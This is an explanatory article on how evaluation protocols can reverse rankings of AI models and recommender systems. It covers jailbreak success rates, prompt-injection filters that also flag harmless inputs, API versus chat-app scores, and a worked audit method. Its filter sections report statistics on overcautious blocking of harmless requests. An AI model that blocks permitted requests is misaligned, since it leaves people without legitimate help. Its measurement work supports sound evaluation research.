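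Studies also differ in how many tries they allow each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that compared two attacks on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and graded the one that seemed most harmful. For the second, they graded a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective.

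The number of tries per request can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request each time. With one response per request, A's success rate is 10% and B's is 5%. With 50 responses per request, counting a request as a success if any response complies, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Both results are correct, since the first measures how often someone succeeds in one try and the second how often they succeed at least once in 50.

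Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the grader measures it accurately for both systems. A table that copies rates from several papers rarely meets these conditions. Giving every model the same requests, number of tries and grader meets the first condition, but it can leave unequal grading errors like those in the Llama comparison.

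### Harmless requests and false alarms

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests. The filter's precision, here the share of blocked requests that really are harmful, falls as the pool gets more harmless requests for each harmful one. Written with that ratio, the precision formula from the first section becomes

precision = 1 / (1 + ratio × share of harmless requests blocked / share of harmful requests blocked)

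*PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated how the proportion of harmless inputs affects the precision of two filters for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to make a model disobey its user or developer. With nine harmless inputs for each injection, the first filter's precision was 0.893. With 999, it was 0.070, so about 13 of every 14 alarms were false. The second filter's precision fell from 0.813 to 0.038.

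The first filter leads in both cases because it has the lower ratio of false alarms to correct ones. By the formula, the filter with the lower ratio has the higher precision in any mix of harmful and harmless requests, as long as each filter still blocks the same share of each. Adding more of the same harmless requests therefore can't reverse a ranking by precision, although it can reverse a ranking by F1, as in the gene network example. Changing the kind of harmless request can reverse both rankings, because it changes the share that each filter blocks.

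For example, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores a filter by the percentage of harmful requests it blocks minus the percentage of harmless ones it blocks.

| Harmless requests | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87 | 80 |
| Deliberately difficult | 22 | 71 |

Both rows use the same harmful requests. The first filter's score falls by 65 points because it blocks far more of the difficult harmless requests than of the ordinary ones. With about 100 requests of each kind, its 7-point lead on ordinary requests could be chance, but its 49-point deficit on difficult ones is too large for that. Ordinary users may rarely send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but security researchers and doctors might send many, so the better filter depends on who will use the system.

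The source of the harmless examples matters even among ordinary texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a language model as an injection filter with several versions of its instructions. The version that caught the most injections (93%) falsely flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs overall, but 40.6% of a general collection of questions and 91.1% of a set of harmless emails. An evaluator would rank this version first after testing only harmful inputs, but reject it as useless after testing only the emails.

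*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in SmoothLLM, a published defence. SmoothLLM performed poorly on two sets of harmless questions, a problem that had not appeared on the harmless data in the original SmoothLLM paper.

### Developer interfaces and chat apps

Most evaluators test commercial models through an API, which lets programs send requests directly to a model, but most people use a chat app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and web search. A score from one can therefore be wrong for the other, even when the model has the same name.

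In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface. The nine benchmarks mostly covered general abilities but included tests of social bias and excessive agreement with users. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, though the gap varied by system and benchmark. Adjusting the API's settings did not reliably remove the gap.

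If the gap between API and chat app scores were the same for every system, the ranking would not change. The researchers report that rankings can differ between the two, but they could match each chat system only to the closest documented API model. They also used accounts with different subscription levels, so they avoid comparing companies directly. The study is good evidence that API scores can misrepresent a chat app, but weaker evidence about which company's app is safer.

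Web search can reverse the accuracy gap between a model's chat version and its API. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions about bias and safety. With search off, the chat version was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and reversed the gap on one benchmark. The accuracy scores exclude refusals. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether search changes a ranking.

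### A test of voting information

A dispute over interfaces arose before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers given in October about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

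McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, an Anthropic spokesperson objected that part of the research used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

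Claude's error rate would have to fall by about 70% to match ChatGPT's, but only by about a quarter to match Copilot's. So if the web and API answers were even roughly comparable, ChatGPT would still lead Claude, but the objection makes the order of Claude and Copilot less certain.

Refusals could also affect the ranking. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of answers to the same questions in English. As with unmatched film titles, the order can depend on whether these answers count in the total, because including them lowers the error rate of a chatbot that often declines. Gardner's statement doesn't give refusal rates for each chatbot, so readers can't check whether this affected the order.

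Other election tests in 2026 produced very different headline figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That study also counted incomplete answers, so its figure doesn't show that chatbots had improved by October. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the testers also considered bias and the choice of sources.

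### Choosing a model and approving a release

A ranking reversal matters to someone choosing between two models, but a company or regulator deciding whether to release one model needs to know whether its score stays on the right side of a limit under every defensible protocol. A stable ranking doesn't show this, and the question isn't necessarily harder to answer when the ranking changes.

Zhang's results show the difference. Suppose the limit is a harmful rate of 20%, a figure chosen only for this example.

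| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Wordings under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 10 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 wordings, but whether it meets the limit depends on the wording. If the limit were 30%, GLM-5 and Sonnet would both pass under every wording, so the change in their order wouldn't affect the decision.

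A grader that is equally strict with every model can change which models pass without changing their ranking. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, one benchmark's grader labelled about 97% of the responses to that benchmark's requests unsafe, while the other four graders labelled between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. A limit on the share of unsafe responses therefore means little unless it specifies the grader and the requests.

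The limit can also apply to each category instead of the average. If models A and B from the first example had to stay below 15% for both fraud and privacy, B would pass and A would fail, whatever the mix of requests.

A filter can also rank inputs well without having a usable threshold. The first *PIDS-Bench* filter had an AUPR of 0.9985, so it almost always gave injections higher scores than harmless inputs. But no threshold reduced false alarms on harmless inputs about security to 5% while catching a useful share of injections. Among thresholds that caught at least half, the lowest false alarm rate was 15.5%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviewed published defences against a related kind of manipulation and found that 12 had no reported false alarm rate at the threshold they used.

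A low measured rate may also not be enough to decide on a release if the harm is rare and severe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much a limited number of tests can show about rare failures. If a model gives no harmful responses to 400 independently chosen requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure, and a grader that could be trusted to catch any failure.

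## How to audit and report the sensitivity of a ranking

An evaluator can find out how much a ranking depends on the protocol by scoring the same models under other reasonable protocols and counting the pairs that change order. Much of this takes only seconds if the evaluator has kept the models' raw outputs. It is harder to decide which protocols are reasonable and what to do about a reversal. The audit has six steps:

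1. State the question that the ranking should answer.
2. List the defensible protocols before seeing any results.
3. Run the models and store their raw outputs and full lists of scores.
4. Score the stored outputs under each protocol.
5. Compute the reversal rate, Kendall's tau and the champion set.
6. Check which changes are larger than chance would produce.

### Choosing protocols before seeing results

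A protocol is defensible if an evaluator could choose it for the stated question without knowing which model it favours. "Which recommender is best?" is too vague to rule out any protocol, but "Which recommender most often puts a user's next purchase in the top ten of the whole catalogue?" specifies the candidate set, the metric and the cutoff, and leaves open only details such as how to break ties.

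The question also determines what has to be the same for every model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises using the same scoring criteria and graders throughout. It allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who tune prompts should do so on items that are not used for the final result. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

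Preregistration, or listing the protocols in advance, stops the evaluator from dropping those under which a favoured model loses. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered a plan to test six language models on safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and listed 29 choices that another researcher might have made differently.

Researchers can change a registered plan as long as they disclose the change. Gringras found that questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were testing factual recall. He added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

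### Storing outputs and rescoring them

The data an evaluator stores limits which protocols anyone can try later. Parupudi released a right-or-wrong mark for every model, question and harness setting, and a reader can use these marks to recompute every number in the paper in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor. But testing a different parser would require the text of the models' replies.

An auditor can also use logs of intermediate steps to explain a change in scores. One of Gringras's scaffolds splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model, and combines their answers. It lowered average measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The scaffold had turned many multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had labelled answer options before the split, but any given copy (the first, the second, and so on) received the options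 for at most five of them.

For a recommender, the evaluator should store a score for every item in the catalogue. Yu and Ha point out that one such list per test case is enough for both full ranking and sampled metrics. With uniform negatives, even the correct item's rank is enough. If it ranks r among N items and the test draws K different negatives, then

expected reciprocal rank = [C(N, K + 1) − C(N − r, K + 1)] / [r × C(N − 1, K)]

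where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an item ranked second of five with one negative, this gives (10 − 3) / (2 × 4) = 0.875. That is correct, because three of the four possible negatives leave the item in first place and one pushes it down to second. Popularity sampling needs the whole list, because the result depends on which items rank above the correct one.

### A worked audit of four recommenders

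Amazon Beauty is the dataset from Dallmann and colleagues' comparison of samplers that the earlier table left out. It has 40,226 users and 54,542 products. Suppose the question is which model most often puts a user's next product in the top ten of the whole catalogue. These are the Recall@10 scores under full ranking and with 100 negatives from each sampler:

| Model | Full | Popularity | Uniform |
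|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.036 | 0.241 | 0.420 |
| NARM | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.417 |
| GRU | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.349 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.027 | 0.281 | 0.425 |

The next step is to calculate the margin for each of the six pairs. Each row lists the model that ranks higher in the full catalogue first, so a negative margin means the pair's order has reversed.

| Pair | Full | Popularity | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
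| SASRec − NARM | +0.003 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| SASRec − GRU | +0.005 | +0.053 | +0.071 |
| SASRec − BERT4Rec | +0.009 | −0.040 | −0.005 |
| NARM − GRU | +0.002 | +0.055 | +0.068 |
| NARM − BERT4Rec | +0.006 | −0.038 | −0.008 |
| GRU − BERT4Rec | +0.004 | −0.093 | −0.076 |

Popularity sampling reverses four of the six model pairs, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. Uniform sampling reverses three, so tau is 0. All three involve BERT4Rec, which moves from last place to first while the other three models keep their order.

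The two samplers agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a tau of 0.67. An evaluator who used one sampler to check the other would have found the same winner twice and might have concluded the ranking was reliable.

The question is about the whole catalogue, so full ranking answers it directly, while the samplers only approximate the answer. SASRec is therefore the only champion for this question. If all three protocols were defensible, the champion set would also include BERT4Rec. The reversals measure how badly the samplers approximate full ranking on this dataset.

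### Separating protocol effects from chance

Some reversals happen only because two models score almost the same. To check for this, the evaluator can randomly draw as many test cases as the original test had, with replacement, and recompute the margins. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible values for each margin. A reversal is clear if the margin's 95% interval lies entirely above zero under one protocol and entirely below zero under the other.

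The evaluator should keep all models' results for a test case together when drawing it, because this makes real differences easier to detect. Suppose models A and B both succeed for 300 of 1,000 users, A alone succeeds for 30 more, and B alone for 10 more. A's success rate is then 0.02 higher than B's. Treating the two models' results as unrelated gives this difference a standard error of 0.021, so it could easily be chance. Pairing the results by user reduces the standard error to 0.006, less than a third of the difference.

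The averages for Amazon Beauty allow only unpaired standard errors, which probably overstate the noise because the models are likely to succeed for many of the same users. Even so, SASRec's lead over BERT4Rec under full ranking is about 7 standard errors, and BERT4Rec's lead with popularity sampling is about 13, so that reversal is clear for these trained models. The reversal between SASRec and NARM is doubtful, because NARM's lead of 0.002 is less than one standard error. BERT4Rec's lead over SASRec with uniform sampling is only about 1.4 standard errors, so its first place there is uncertain too.

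Resampling test cases doesn't account for random variation between training runs. On Reddit data, Yu and Ha found that adding a module to one model improved its full-catalogue score by 0.172. Resampling the test events gave an interval of 0.162 to 0.181, but using three separate training runs gave an interval of −0.014 to 0.357. Although the test contained plenty of events, three training runs were too few to show that the module reliably helps.

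Rerunning a language model with identical settings can also change its score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to judge two models' answers to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. Repeating the default setup moved the average score by only about one point, but the winner-or-tie result changed on 21.2% of prompts. Three unchanged runs placed one of the models 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A rise of four places after a protocol change would therefore be weak evidence that the protocol mattered.

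Yorke subtracts this background variation from the effect of changing the instructions. When the judge had to put accuracy first, the result changed from the default setup on 26.9% of prompts. Repeating the judgments with the same instructions changed 21.2% of results under the default instructions and 19.3% under the new ones, an average of 20.25%. The new instructions therefore added about 6.7 percentage points. An evaluator could likewise subtract the average reversal rate between unchanged runs from the reversal rate between protocols.

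Each setup needs its own repeats, because the share of results that changed in Yorke's experiment ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%, depending on the setup. Consistency alone doesn't make a protocol better. The judge was most consistent when it gave a verdict without explaining its reasoning, but in one such setup it also called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% by default.

### Three causes of reversals and their remedies

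If a ranking reversal is too large to be due to chance, the right response depends on its cause. The protocol may approximate its target poorly, names or answers may have been matched incorrectly, or the protocols may measure different things.

If the protocol approximates the target poorly, the target is still valid, but the evaluator needs a better way to measure it. A somewhat larger sample isn't enough on Amazon Beauty, where Dallmann and colleagues sampled almost half the catalogue and the order of the models still differed from the order under full ranking. Ranking the full catalogue solves the problem. When the catalogue is too large for that, Yu and Ha recommend keeping the full ranking as the target and reporting how often the retriever finds the correct item and how far the approximate ranking is from the exact one.

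A matching error makes at least one of the results wrong, as when the SWE-bench parser misread test names. The evaluator should fix the error, rescore every model and withdraw the old ranking, because listing it as another defensible result would present a known mistake as valid. Misreading answers can be just as serious. Gringras found that using keywords instead of a language-model judge to detect refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

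Two rankings can both be right if they answer different questions, as with the binding and silencing networks for genes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built test sets of 1,000 items from the same pool in four ways, including random selection and copying the mix of topics on Chatbot Arena. It found that the mix could change which of two models ranked higher and which model an evaluator would choose. The remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each question or let readers set the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that let readers set the weights, and cites a prototype leaderboard where readers change the weights of groups of prompts and see the new order.

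The same protocol can belong to different categories depending on why the evaluator chose it. Popularity sampling is a poor approximation when the evaluator uses it to save time on a full ranking, but it can also serve as a separate test of whether models can do more than recommend popular items.

Averaging across protocols is not a general solution. On Amazon Beauty, the average of the three scores is 0.244 for BERT4Rec and 0.232 for SASRec, but BERT4Rec leads because the sampled scores are about ten times as large as the full-catalogue scores and dominate the average. Averaging ranks instead gives both models 2.0, because BERT4Rec's better ranks under the two sampled protocols offset SASRec's better rank in the full-catalogue ranking, which is the one of interest. Averaging a correct result with one that contains a matching error keeps part of the error, and averaging results that measure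 different things makes sense only with a reason for the weights.

### Screening for pairs at risk

A full audit can take a lot of work, so an evaluator may want to know which pairs of models are most likely to reverse. Kendiukhov proposes a screening rule that flags every pair whose original margin is below B, where B is a bound on how much any margin shifts. Only these pairs can reverse, because a reversal requires the margin to shift by more than its original size.

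If B is the largest shift observed, the rule catches every reversal among the comparisons used to set B. But new data may have larger shifts, and one large shift can make the rule useless. On Amazon Beauty, for example, the largest shift is 0.097, between GRU and BERT4Rec. Every margin in the full ranking is below 0.01, so the rule flags all six pairs.

Kendiukhov tested the rule with a lower bound, chosen on two tissues and applied to the third. A bound near the 25th percentile of the shifts gave the best balance, with recall of 0.636 and precision of 0.237. Those figures match 59 flags, 14 of them correct and 45 false alarms, with eight of the 22 candidate set reversals missed. About 24% of the flagged comparisons reversed, compared with 11% of the others.

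The rule missed more than a third of the reversals, although Kendiukhov describes its recall as high. It can help an evaluator decide which pairs to check first, but it can't rule out reversals among the remaining pairs.

### Multiverse analysis and very wide grids

Social scientists face a similar problem when reasonable ways of analysing the same data lead to different conclusions. In a multiverse analysis, they run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve plots those results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. If the lowest results all share one choice, the reader can see it.

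The number of combinations grows quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study under 960 combinations and had to split the curves by machine-learning algorithm and statistical test. Gringras limited the main analysis to 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. A separate exploratory analysis had 384.

These methods usually track one result, such as the size of an effect, but a leaderboard has a margin for every pair of models. An evaluator could draw a curve for each important pair and summarise the rest with the reversal rate, tau and champion set.

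The share of protocols a model wins depends on how many variants of each choice the evaluator includes, so it isn't the probability that the model is best. In Parupudi's test, gemma4-31b beat qwen3-14b by 16 settings to eight. If the grid had included six more option orders with digit labels, and qwen3-14b had won those too, the count would have been 16 to 14 with the same models.

A serious objection is that a wide enough set of protocols can make any ranking look fragile. This is partly correct for the champion set, because adding a protocol can add a champion but never remove one. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann et al., 2026) found that most of the algorithms tested ranked first under at least some settings. That finding alone is weak evidence about whether one algorithm is usually better than another.

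The objection is weaker against an audit that reports margins and counts reversals for each pair. Parupudi's grid reversed the order of gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b in 21 of 26 settings, but that of qwen3-32b and qwen3-4b in only one, so it did not make every pair look fragile. Parupudi also acknowledges that choosing the settings was a judgment and lists them all, so a reader who rejects some can recount without them.

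Other checks have also found stable results. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten benchmarks. Rankings tended to be stable on language-model benchmarks such as HELM MMLU and LiveBench, but elsewhere they could change with the choice of metrics and datasets. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) replaced its default language-model judge with another, and all nine of its main results held. The check didn't cover five benchmarks that used their own judges.

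Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance and repeating each one unchanged. A small set can still miss the choices that matter. Klüttermann and colleagues found that rankings depended little on random seeds and much more on hyperparameters (the settings of each algorithm) and the number of datasets. An audit that changed only the seeds would have made those rankings look far more reliable than they were.

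### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to rerun the evaluation and to see how much the order depends on it. These are the main items:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | The rule for including items, the number of items, and whether the correct one is always present |
| Sampler | How likely each item is to become a negative, the number drawn, and the number of repeated draws |
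| Identifier mapping | The matching rule, the database version and each model's coverage |
| Missing items | How many answers each model left unmatched, refused or unreadable, and how they affected the score |
| Harness | The prompt, option order, method of reading answers, grader and software version |
| Model version | The exact name, provider, test date, reasoning settings and active safeguards |
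| Score band | The lowest and highest scores across the listed protocols |

Coverage, refusals and unreadable answers need a separate figure for each model, because an average can hide unequal losses.

A score range is useful only when the protocols measure on a comparable scale. The range of 31% to 89% for gemma4-31b shows that the harness strongly affects scores on the same questions. BERT4Rec's range on Amazon Beauty, 0.027 to 0.425, mostly reflects the use of fewer candidates in some protocols, so its range of ranks, from first to last, is more informative. The evaluator should also report each first-place model's lead over second place and the number of protocols that reverse each pair of adjacent models.

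A brief note under the table can report this sensitivity. For Amazon Beauty, it could read: "SASRec ranks first by Recall@10 over the full catalogue, with 0.036 against NARM's 0.033. With 100 sampled negatives, BERT4Rec ranks first. Four of the six model pairs reverse order under popularity sampling, and three do under uniform sampling."

Kendiukhov similarly recommends that gene network researchers test at least two candidate sets and two reference networks, report the reversals, and flag the pairs at risk. They can often do all of this with existing outputs.

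### What evaluators disclose now

Several groups have proposed standard formats for these details. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary to accompany each evaluation. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) stores results in a shared format that records who ran the test, which model and settings they used, how they calculated the score and, where available, the result for each test item. Readers could use the item-level results to do much of the audit themselves.

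The Evaluation Cards project combines such records with information about benchmarks and models. It warns readers when scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between test setups or organisations. This is the closest of the three formats to a sensitivity check, but it compares scores instead of rankings and does not account for sampling noise. The project also has to decide when names such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" refer to the same model, so its results depend on identifier mapping.

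Current reports contain much less than these formats ask for. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. They had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. These figures cover developers' reports in general, so they don't show whether laboratories' 2026 system cards are better than older ones. Some settings may appear in the documents but be missing from the database.

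Outside checks are also rare, as 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan, although such plans may have existed.

A benchmark's settings can be ambiguous even when its operators publish them. According to Yorke, the documentation for Arena-Hard v2.0 lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. A score labelled only "Arena-Hard v2.0" could therefore come from either judge. In an earlier run of Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed the average score but changed the result on 38.3% of prompts.

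Government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more demanding. The network tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings. They should also report uncertainty and record the settings they tried and discarded. None of the steps involves recomputing a ranking under other protocols, and the guidance excludes red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

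In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for running benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Better uncertainty estimates help with the last step of the audit, but they don't show how the ranking would change under an untested protocol.

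### Cost and secret test content

The work needed to recheck a ranking depends on whether the ranked models have to run again. Changing the tie rule, gene-name mapping or treatment of missing answers requires only the stored outputs. Changing the language-model grader means regrading every answer, and changing the prompt or option order means collecting new answers.

Full ranking for Amazon Beauty requires computing about 2.2 billion scores per model, which take up roughly 9 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ranking each correct product against 100 negatives requires only about 4 million scores. However, the evaluator can reuse the scores from full ranking for any sampler.

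The audit usually takes more computation with language models. One harness setting in Parupudi's test required 44,148 answers from the 12 models, and the 24 settings that generated text required about 1.06 million. Changing one choice at a time would have reduced those 24 settings to nine and the answers to about 397,000, but it would have missed an interaction. Option order never changed the winner with plain letters, but it did with a prompt that explicitly asked for the answer letter, where gemma4-31b won under four orders and qwen3-14b under two. A reasonable compromise is to vary one choice at a time and then test combinations only for the leading models.

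Evaluators can't always publish their test questions, because some contain dangerous information and models may train on any that become public. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that scores models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

Even with a secret test, an evaluator can publish the protocols, the number of test items, each model's coverage and the reversal rates. If the evaluator also publishes right-or-wrong marks under random item numbers, outsiders can recompute the rankings and resample the test cases. An independent reviewer with access to the content would still have to check whether the grader had misread an answer or a question was flawed.
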